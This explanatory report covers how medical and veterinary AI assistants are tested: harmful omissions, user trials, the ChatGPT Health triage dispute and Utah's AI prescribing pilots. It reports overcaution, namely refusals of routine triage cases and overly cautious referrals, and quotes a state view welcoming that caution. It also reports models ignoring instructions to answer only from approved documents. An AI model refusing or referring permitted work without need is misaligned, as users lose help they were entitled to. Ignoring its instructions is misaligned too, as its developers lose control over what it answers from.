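For a buyer, though, the argument is mostly about a ranking that the data can't settle, because the four products' severe-error rates were too close to separate. Newer claims have the same problem. In late November, Medscape reported that its own model had scored 88.6% on NOHARM, compared with 86.2% for what it said was the best published rival score. Medscape ran that test itself, and a 2.4-point lead is small for a benchmark of 100 cases.

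### Having a second model review the answer

A second model can catch what the first one left out. Wu and colleagues compared three methods: a model revising its own answer, a different model revising it, and several models answering separately before another combined their answers. In the July version, review by a second model scored 2.6 points higher than self-review.

The gain is modest and depends on which model comes last. The three best combinations all ended with GPT-5.5, and the researchers warn that combining models without regard to their order or strength can lower the score. A weak model reviewing a strong model's answer may delete a correct recommendation.

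Using a different model as the reviewer probably helps because it leaves out different things. But if the assistant's search missed the warning about goats' milk, a reviewer that receives the same passages has no more evidence than the first model had. The reviewer should therefore run its own search, or work from a short checklist such as "dose, waiting periods, who must not take it, when to call a vet". A developer can easily test the reviewer by running the same questions with and without it, and counting the omissions it repairs and the unneeded advice it adds.

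### Why longer answers are not always safer

The easiest way to reduce omissions is to write more. In the July version, recall rose with answer length. But an assistant tends to give its most obvious recommendations first, and each additional one is less likely to be necessary. The invented figures below are for a case that requires six actions.

| Recommendations in the answer | Necessary actions included | Omissions | Unneeded recommendations |
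|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Going from 5 recommendations to 20 removes both omissions but adds 13 things the patient does not need. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what was missing and what was added. An extra sentence about drinking water does little harm, but an unnecessary scan can lead to further tests, and an unnecessary drug has side effects. If one of the two omissions was a referral to emergency care, most doctors would accept a lot of unnecessary advice to have that referral included.

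NOHARM's scoring favours longer answers. A severe error weighs 72 times as much as an equivocal action. In the urinary infection example, adding six equivocal suggestions to a perfect answer would lower its precision only from 1 to 0.95. The physicians also rated only medical harm to the patient, so the cost of a wasted test does not count. To limit padding, the team reduces recall for answers longer than about 1,570 characters, or roughly 250 words. This correction and the zero for severe errors barely changed the ranking of the models.

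When the researchers encouraged complete answers, the general models improved but the retrieval systems got worse. The companies that make the retrieval systems have probably already tuned them for completeness, so further prompting mostly adds clutter. A developer should compare several answer lengths on the validation set before instructing a system to be thorough.

Readers can also miss the most important line in a long answer. In the trial of 101 physicians that accompanied the benchmark, doctors often left out valuable recommendations the AI had given them. So even if a developer gets a model to include advice it used to omit, a hurried reader may still miss it. Putting the warning first and the optional advice last doesn't lower a benchmark score and may do more good than adding another paragraph.

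### Which errors dominate in other studies

Other studies divide errors in different ways, and their percentages mean little without the denominator.

| Test | What the team counted | Missing content | Wrong or unmatched content |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM, December 2025 | All harmful errors | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| NOHARM, December 2025 | Severe errors | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| NOHARM, July 2026 | Severe errors | Over 80% | Under 20% |
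| Goat assistant | 16 recurring errors | 8 | 5 (the other 3 were correct answers) |
| LiveMedBench | Criteria that six models failed | 50% to 68% of completeness criteria | 38% to 50% of accuracy criteria |
| PetQA, GPT-4.1 | Statements in the vet's answer and in the model's | 32.2% of the vet's were missing | 46.5% of the model's had no support in the vet's answer |

PetQA is the only row in which unmatched content clearly outweighs missing content, but its unmatched content includes true statements that the vet did not make. NOHARM has a long list of options for every case, so an answer has many chances to leave something out. Much of the disagreement about which error is most common therefore comes from differences in the marking keys. The NOHARM and LiveMedBench rows both indicate that missing content is a large problem for human medical advice, whatever its exact share.

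Drug questions may be different, because a single wrong number can do more harm than several omissions. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence's answers about medicines that found mistakes including a dangerously high dose and misread research. These are errors of commission, though OpenEvidence belongs to the group of products with the fewest severe errors on NOHARM. Consultation cases, in which the doctor mostly needs to know what to do next, are not a good test of whether an assistant gets doses right.

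The type of error also varies between models and subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm of omissions from 0 to 4 in 60 scenarios. In nine scenarios on harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and Opus, an Anthropic model, averaged 0.7. In ten scenarios about urgent situations, their averages were much closer, at 0.7 and 0.5. This may be because some models leave out information on sensitive subjects, where a cautious answer can omit what the person needs.

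Systems also err in different directions when advising on urgency. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies. In the paper's own test, OpenEvidence tended to err towards caution. A single error rate that combined both kinds of error would hide the difference that matters most to a patient.

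### Making a list for animals

Animal-health studies have barely begun to count omissions. The goat study and PetQA measure missing content but do not grade it by the harm it could do. VetScore cannot detect missing content. There appears to be no veterinary equivalent of NOHARM.

The method would transfer well, but a veterinary list needs to record who could be harmed. NOHARM's raters considered only medical harm to the patient. If a vet followed that rule for the fenbendazole question, leaving out the milk warning might count as no harm, because the drug residue affects the people who drink the milk and not the goat.

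| Action | Should the answer include it? | Who is at risk from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Warn against use in goats that are giving milk | Yes | People who drink the milk |
| Give the 6-day wait before slaughter | Yes | People who eat the meat |
| Ask what the goat weighs | Yes | The goat |
| Recommend 10 mg/kg without a vet's order | No | People who eat the meat |
| Recommend worming the whole herd on a fixed schedule | No | The herd, through resistant worms |

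Raters also have to decide what a farmer can do. "Call a vet today" may be essential advice where a vet is an hour away, but herders in a remote area with no vet can't follow it, so the list for them needs an action they can take themselves. If the law requires farmers to report a disease, leaving that out should count as severe even if the sick animal would recover without help.

Three vets, rather than 29 physicians, would be enough to make a first list. With 30 cases and 20 options per case, each vet would rate 600 options, which takes five hours at half a minute per rating. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes having a jury of language models judge harm instead, which would be cheaper. However, general principles about harm do not specify which warning a particular case requires, and the models may all overlook the same warning. If a team can afford only a few hours of a vet's time, the best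 use of them is probably to have the vet write down the necessary actions before the models start judging.

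## Testing with the people who will use it

An assistant can include every action on a vet's list and still leave its user badly advised. The farmer with the goat might not know to mention that the family drinks its milk. They might read the dose at the top of the reply and miss the warning further down, or pick the wrong illness from three suggestions. A test in which one expert writes the question and another marks the answer cannot detect these problems.

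Doctors find missing details by asking for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. An assistant has only what the user types unless it asks for more. The goat assistant asks for more when a farmer's description is incomplete.

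Users can also overlook a useful question from the chatbot. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, describes a reply to a dizzy user in which the one useful step, a request for more information, came at the very end. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advising more urgent care than it needs.

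### A trial with 1,298 people

The most direct evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The team recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine falling ill at home.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, choosing from five levels that ranged from self-care at home to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions each scenario could suggest. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

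The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant did up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models to see how they did on their own.

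| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

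People with a language model were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded at most 48% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what care to seek. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

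Choosing the right care matters more for safety than naming the condition, because someone with a dangerous headache can go to hospital without knowing what it is called. The models' own mistakes also explain more of the failures in choosing care. Llama 3 alone chose the right care less than half the time, and the gap between its accuracy and that of its users could be due to chance. For naming conditions, nearly all of the loss in accuracy arose in the exchange between the model and the person.

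Bean and colleagues included Command R+ because it searches the open internet before it answers. Its users did no better than the others, so retrieval did not remove the problem. But no group in the trial used Command R+ with search switched off, so we can't tell whether retrieval helped or hurt.

### Where the advice got lost

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but they suggested one in only about 69% of their chats with participants, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the chats and the participants' final answers.

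To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The participants had a written description to work from, whereas real patients know their own bodies better but have to decide for themselves which sensations to mention.

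The models made mistakes too. Two gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Another recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, caused in this scenario by bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which would alarm a doctor but which a patient might not think to type.

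Participants also struggled to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

People's opinions of a system were a poor guide to how well it served them. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they were no better at choosing care and named fewer relevant conditions.

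The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25. Someone who was really ill might try harder, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results could differ for rare ones. All three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). There appears to be no published repeat with newer models and human users. Better models would probably make fewer of the mistakes in the transcripts, but nobody has shown that people now give them enough information or choose better among their suggestions.

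### Exam scores and simulated users

Recruiting people is slow, so developers would like a faster test that predicts the same result. Bean and colleagues checked two such tests. The first used 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

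The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o the scenario and prompted it to act as someone with no medical knowledge seeking help from one of the three models. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. Their results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

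The simulation barely showed which scenarios were hardest for real people. If it had, it could have been useful even if its results were always too optimistic. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing care, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real results. A newer model with better instructions might imitate patients more accurately, but a developer would have to check it against real people first.

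*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes an assistant that retrieves one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts and follows it while talking to the patient. The assistant ranked the right flowchart among its top three in 95.29% of 2,000 tests and followed the charts correctly in 99.10% of 37,200 tests. These results are good evidence that the software works as designed, but because all the conversations were simulated, they do not show that a worried person would give it the right answers or follow its advice.

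### Written emergencies and ChatGPT Health

A second study in *Nature Medicine* that month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), attracted more attention. It tested OpenAI's health product within days of its launch in January. No patients or members of the public took part. Doctors wrote the cases and the researchers submitted them. Ranji's commentary on both studies, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, describes them as tests of what happens when patients enter their symptoms, but that fits only the Oxford-led trial.

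The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, and 960 responses in total. Half of the cases had one correct level of urgency, and for the other half two neighbouring levels were acceptable. The table covers the cases with one correct level.

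| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | |

The headline figure of 51.6% represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In some of these asthma responses, ChatGPT Health mentioned the warning signs and then called the patient's ability to speak in full sentences reassuring. The team later tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent all 128 cases to the emergency department.

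Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate was 17%. Both this figure and the 52% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the more natural measure. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the team's own institution, says the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases requiring emergency care. This is true for the two conditions in the main test but not for all six combined. The study does show that ChatGPT Health could recognise a textbook emergency and still misjudge one that was getting worse.

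The effect of a friend or relative playing the symptoms down was also narrower than the headlines suggested. In the cases with two acceptable levels, such a remark raised the share of responses that departed from the usual advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. The published odds ratio of 11.7 looks larger than this fourfold rise because it compares versions of the same case. Of the 32 changed responses with such a remark, 30 were still within the acceptable range. Of the 40 changes with or without a remark, only 21 were towards less urgent care.

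The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that, among cases with one correct answer that needed care within 48 hours, 17.9% were under-triaged without the remark and 13.4% with it. This difference could be due to chance, so the remark mattered mainly in borderline cases. According to the supplement, the product runs on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, so the results are weak evidence about larger or newer models.

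ChatGPT Health also showed its suicide crisis line banner inconsistently. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions, and for two of those four it appeared in fewer than half of the responses. They suggest that this may be the most serious failure they found. This finding does not depend on the two disputed emergencies.

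### The dispute over the format

In each prompt, ChatGPT Health was told to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had designed the product for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety.

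The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer had raised a similar objection before publication, asking for open-ended answers and for questions closer to what a patient would write. The researchers replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of each change. They also argued that real users give less complete information, so their results were probably optimistic. The same reviewer later pointed out that most of the variations had hardly changed the advice, so the 960 tests of the product were not really separate.

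In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had a model rewrite the cases in a patient's words without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

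| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | One letter | 20.8% |

The same models therefore produced results anywhere from 17% to 50%. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and they classed every miss as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". But the models being tested had usually told the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared. The judges had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so the conditional advice about the emergency department did not count.

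An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural wording fixes triage errors, but the team has withdrawn that claim. The first experiment had supported it. On a similar asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. In the second experiment, free text made the emergency score worse. The format clearly affects the result, but a tester cannot assume whether free text will help or hurt.

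Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases, but the physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. If that physician is right, most of the 33 misses would not count as misses. One physician's opinion does not overturn a standard that three others set from published guidelines, but it shows how much the headline result depends on a single case.

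The criticism also has limits, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health and based their emergency figures on only four cases. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the same four basic cases (25%), which is not far from the six models' 16.7%. The models also gave new answers in each format, so the difference may come partly from changes in the advice and partly from how the judges scored it.

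The conditional answers are a reason to test this argument with users. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is reasonable advice for someone who owns a meter, uses it and understands the reading. Of the free-text answers, 60% made urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A patient who answers may get better advice than either test measured, but one who closes the app after the first paragraph may not.

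### The same cases in OpenEvidence

Jia and colleagues gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence. This was another test with written cases and no users.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Stay-at-home cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Correct, of the clear cases it answered | 66.2% | 71.3% |
| Correct, of all 480 clear cases | 66.2% | about 67% |
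| Effect of a relative's reassurance | Changed some borderline advice | None detected |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies, about 8 of 64 compared with 33 for the other system, and all of its misses were in versions without test results. It over-triaged slightly more often, but the difference is trivial, about 85 responses compared with 83. OpenEvidence also appears more accurate, but only because its refusals to give a triage level for 31 of the clear cases were left out. If those are counted as not correct, the two systems are almost equal.

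All 65 refusals across the 960 prompts were for mild or routine cases described only by their symptoms. A doctor who gets such a refusal can examine the patient, but a member of the public might take it as a sign that something is seriously wrong, or give up and guess.

Jia and colleagues compared their results with the earlier ones rather than running the two products side by side. The comparison suggests that OpenEvidence is more cautious about these two emergencies, which is useful. Like the other product comparisons, however, it does not show that retrieval is the reason.

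### When the user is a doctor

Doctors might get more from an assistant because they know which details matter. Wu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial that accompanied the NOHARM benchmark. Each of 101 US generalist physicians wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource, including commercial medical assistants.

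The physicians' plans were better when they had access to AI, whereas the public in the Oxford-led trial did not benefit from it. But the models and tasks were different, and the physicians' gain was modest. They still scored below the leading models working alone. Some did not use the AI at all, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it.

Many appropriate recommendations appeared in the chat but not in the physicians' plans. If the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 made, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's recommendations alone. The physicians' plans therefore included useful recommendations that GPT-5.4 had not made, and vice versa.

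The doctors did not necessarily reject vital advice every time. Many omissions on NOHARM concern counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may consider too obvious to write down or someone else's job. The trial also marked written plans, so nobody knows how many of the missing actions the doctors would have taken with a real patient.

People who follow the AI more closely may also accept more of its mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six fictitious cases. Some could consult error-free suggestions from GPT-4o, and others could consult suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and the group offered the flawed ones had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Training that only encourages doctors to accept more of the AI's advice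 could reduce omissions but make them more likely to follow wrong advice. Testers should therefore include some wrong advice in user trials and count how often people catch it.

### Evidence from everyday use

In a live clinic, patients interrupt, records are incomplete, and the clinician may not ask for advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. In the first version, from February 2024, a language model commented on a visit when the clinician requested it. Penda rated these comments and gave the lowest mark to actively harmful advice, including wrong diagnoses, unnecessary tests and treatments unsuitable for the area. Penda saw some qualitative improvements in care after clinicians received the comments. This is encouraging, but clinicians who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so a fair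 comparison needs similar visits without the tool.

This problem remains even in studies with many users. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* examines 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, from January to August 2025. Users could choose a fixed questionnaire or a chat with a language model. The logs include the length of each session, the urgency level the tool assigned, and what users said they would do next. Users may not do what they said they would, and those who choose the chat may be younger or less ill than those who choose the questionnaire.

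Reviews have found the same weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice on symptoms rely largely on what people intend to do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies to include, published between 2018 and 2024, and all four tested fixed-rule systems rather than language models.

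### Farmers and pet owners

The evidence for animal owners is even thinner. The studies of the goat, pig, sheep and pet systems graded answers but did not measure what owners did with them. The International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI) did ask people to try its Nairobi chatbot at a workshop in December 2025. According to CGIAR, participants found that the chatbot gave high relevance scores to passages that had little to do with the question. They also asked for a full conversation feature, which the chatbot would need to ask a herder for a missing detail and use the reply.

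Users can rate the ILRI chatbot's answers with stars for accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. These ratings could reveal confusing replies, but a herder who is told the wrong dose has no way of knowing to rate the answer poorly. CGIAR's account includes no figures on whether the chatbot led anyone to treat an animal better.

A trial could copy the design of Bean and colleagues at modest cost. Farmers would receive a description of a sick animal. Half of them, chosen at random, would use the assistant, and the rest would use their normal sources, such as a neighbour, a feed shop or a vet's phone line. The trial needs this control group because people already make many mistakes without AI. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites studies in which laypeople chose the right level of urgency for human illness 47% to 62% of the time. That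 paper also took its test cases from real triage failures reported to regulators. A veterinary team could do the same with cases in which an owner waited too long.

Pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail would show whether users recognise that the detail matters. One farmer might have a 40 kg goat that is not giving milk, and another might have a goat of the same weight that is. For the goat not giving milk, the label dose of fenbendazole is 200 mg, or 2 ml of the 10% liquid. The researchers could give the farmer a syringe and a bottle of coloured water and measure how much they draw up. For the goat in milk, the right action is to call a vet before giving anything.

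| Stage | What to record for the goat in milk |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether the farmer mentioned the milk, or the assistant asked about it |
| Reply | Whether it warned against using the drug |
| Understanding | Whether the farmer can explain the warning in their own words |
| Action | Whether the farmer left the syringe empty and called a vet |

Recording each stage shows the developer what to fix. If farmers do not mention the milk, the assistant needs to ask. If the warning appears but farmers still fill the syringe, the developer needs to move or reword it. The trial should use the same language and device as the real service, because farmers may miss a warning in a voice call that they would easily see on a screen.

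The number of farmers depends on the size of the improvement the trial has to detect. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of farmers in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares who take the right action. The 1.96 sets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference. Detecting a rise from 45% to 60% takes about 170 farmers per group. If whole cooperatives are assigned to one group or the other, with ten farmers from each and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a cooperative, it takes about 320 per group. Detecting a fall in dangerous actions from 4% to 2% would take more than 1,100 per group, even if farmers were assigned individually.

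A trial with imaginary goats cannot show whether farmers follow the advice when a vet's visit costs money or the milk is their income. Researchers could find out in a later trial with sick animals by phoning farmers a week afterwards and testing milk for drug residues. A vet would have to read every conversation the same day, so that any farmer who had received dangerous advice could be warned before the milk left the farm.

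## Deciding what the assistant may be used for

After testing, someone has to decide whether farmers may use the assistant alone, whether a vet must approve its answers, and which subjects it should avoid. The decision depends not only on the error rate but also on how many questions people will ask, who will catch the mistakes, and what users would have done without the assistant.

### From an error rate to expected harm

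Suppose a livestock assistant will answer 1,000 disease questions a week, and vets found no severe errors in 300 test answers. By the 3/n rule for tests that find no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, the assistant would make about 10 severe errors a week, or 500 a year. If the vets notice only half of the severe errors they read, the upper limit doubles to about 20 a week.

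Now suppose the vets had found 3 severe errors in the 300 answers. The estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the assistant could make anywhere from 3 to 29 severe errors a week. The expected harm is:

Cases of harm per week = N · r · (1 − c) · h

Here N is the number of questions, r is the severe-error rate, c is the share of severe errors that a professional catches before anyone acts, and h is the share of uncaught errors that harm an animal or a person. The example below uses four invented figures. It assumes that h is 20%, that a vet who reviews the answers catches 70% of severe errors, that farmers using their usual sources make a severe mistake in 2% of cases, and that a vet answering without the assistant does so in 0.5%.

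| Who answers | Uncaught severe errors per week | Cases of harm per week |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer, from usual sources | 20 | 4 |
| Vet, without the assistant | 5 | 1 |
| Assistant alone | 10 (3 to 29) | 2 (0.7 to 5.8) |
| Assistant, with a vet approving each answer | 3 (1 to 9) | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.7) |

On these figures, the assistant alone would halve the harm among farmers who cannot reach a vet, though at the upper limit it would increase harm by almost half. It would double the harm among farmers who would otherwise have asked a vet. A cooperative could reasonably offer the assistant to remote herders and withhold it from farmers near a clinic. The cooperative should also find out whether the assistant draws people away from vets, because that changes which row is the right comparison.

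The catch rate is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. To do no worse than a vet working alone, the reviewing vet would have to catch 50% of the severe errors if the assistant's severe error rate is 1%, and 83% if it is 2.9%. Vets probably spot a wrong dose more easily than a missing warning. If 7 of 10 severe errors are omissions and a vet catches half of those and 90% of the rest, the overall catch rate is 62%. A developer can measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the answers that vets review.

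### What each restriction costs

Limiting the topics an assistant covers is the simplest way to reduce harm. Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne treatments in Utah, can choose only treatments that go on the skin. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Such limits work only if the system recognises the cases they exclude. A livestock assistant might be set up to refer every case of blistered feet, but a farmer may type only "my goat is limping". Users with an excluded problem may also turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

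Restricting the assistant to approved documents keeps old drug labels and internet forums out of its sources. Staff have to spend time updating the collection, and the advice won't cover topics missing from the documents. The developer also has to test whether the model uses only those documents, because models sometimes answer from their training data despite instructions not to.

Asking for missing details takes little effort and can prevent serious mistakes. For example, asking whether the goat is giving milk would deal with the most dangerous part of the fenbendazole question. But each extra question gives the user another chance to give up, so the assistant should ask only when the reply could change the advice. Some users won't know the answer. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office considered whether an AI that renews prescriptions should need access to the patient's health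 record, which would supply some of these details.

Having a vet approve every answer is expensive. At three minutes each, 1,000 answers a week take 50 hours, which is more than one full-time job. If the vet approves only answers that mention a dose, a waiting period or a possible notifiable disease, they might have 300 to read, which takes 15 hours. Approval also delays answers, and one that arrives the next morning is little use to someone whose goat is badly bloated.

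Refusals and referrals need particular care because they can raise an accuracy figure while giving users less help. The two invented assistants below receive the same 1,000 questions.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 850 | 720 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 80 |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 85% | 90% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 85% | 72% |

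B gives 70 fewer wrong answers and 130 fewer correct ones, so it refuses 200 more questions. If all wrong answers are equally harmful and all refusals are equally harmful, B is safer only when a wrong answer does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a refusal (200 divided by 70). That may be true for questions about drug doses but not for questions about feed. A developer should therefore publish the refusal rate by topic, along with both accuracy figures.

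A refusal is an omission if the assistant could safely have told the user something they needed. An assistant that declines to advise on the wormer should still give the warning about goats' milk and say how soon to call a vet.

Referrals take up professionals' time, so a company may be tempted to make fewer of them. Utah's agreements require companies to count a referral to a person as the tool working correctly, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by making fewer referrals.

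### How Utah loosens the checks in stages

Utah's prescribing pilots show how to introduce a system under supervision. The AI prescribes for people, which is a narrower job than answering free-text questions, but it raises the same problem of when to relax the checks. In the first pilot, which began in January 2026, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. A physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. In the second phase, the AI can send renewals straight to a pharmacist and the company checks a 10% sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

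In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 655 renewals the physicians agreed with, 65 where they wanted more information, 193 justified referrals and 87 overly cautious ones. In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome".

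Another published figure is less informative. In 97% of cases, either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. The second physician saw only the cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also send the second physician some of the approved cases. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. The state has since begun an independent review.

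The rule for moving to the second phase has also changed. At first, Doctronic needed 250 prescriptions in total, which averaged little more than one for each of the 191 drugs on its list. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines. This is an improvement, but even 250 prescriptions without a severe error would be consistent with a true severe-error rate of 1.2% for the group, and a higher rate for any single drug in it.

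Nolla's pilot, which runs until October 2027, goes further because its AI issues first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

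The state's own description differs. The state requires two physicians per prescription at first, then weekly reviews, and later monthly audits of at least 10%. To advance, a company must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no missed "hard stops" (patients the AI should have blocked or referred).

One hundred patients are enough to reveal a common fault, such as the AI choosing too strong a cream for one patient in ten, but they reveal much less about rare harm. Even if none of the first 600 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be 0.5%, and a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of not appearing among them. The first stage also cannot measure the harm of unsupervised prescribing, because physicians correct the AI's mistakes before patients receive their prescriptions.

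The requirement of no missed hard stops is also less strict than it sounds. If 5 of the 100 patients should be blocked, the pilot tests the requirement only five times. An AI that missed 45% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of passing. Testers can make the test stricter by adding invented patients who should be blocked. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients do better than they would with an ordinary appointment.

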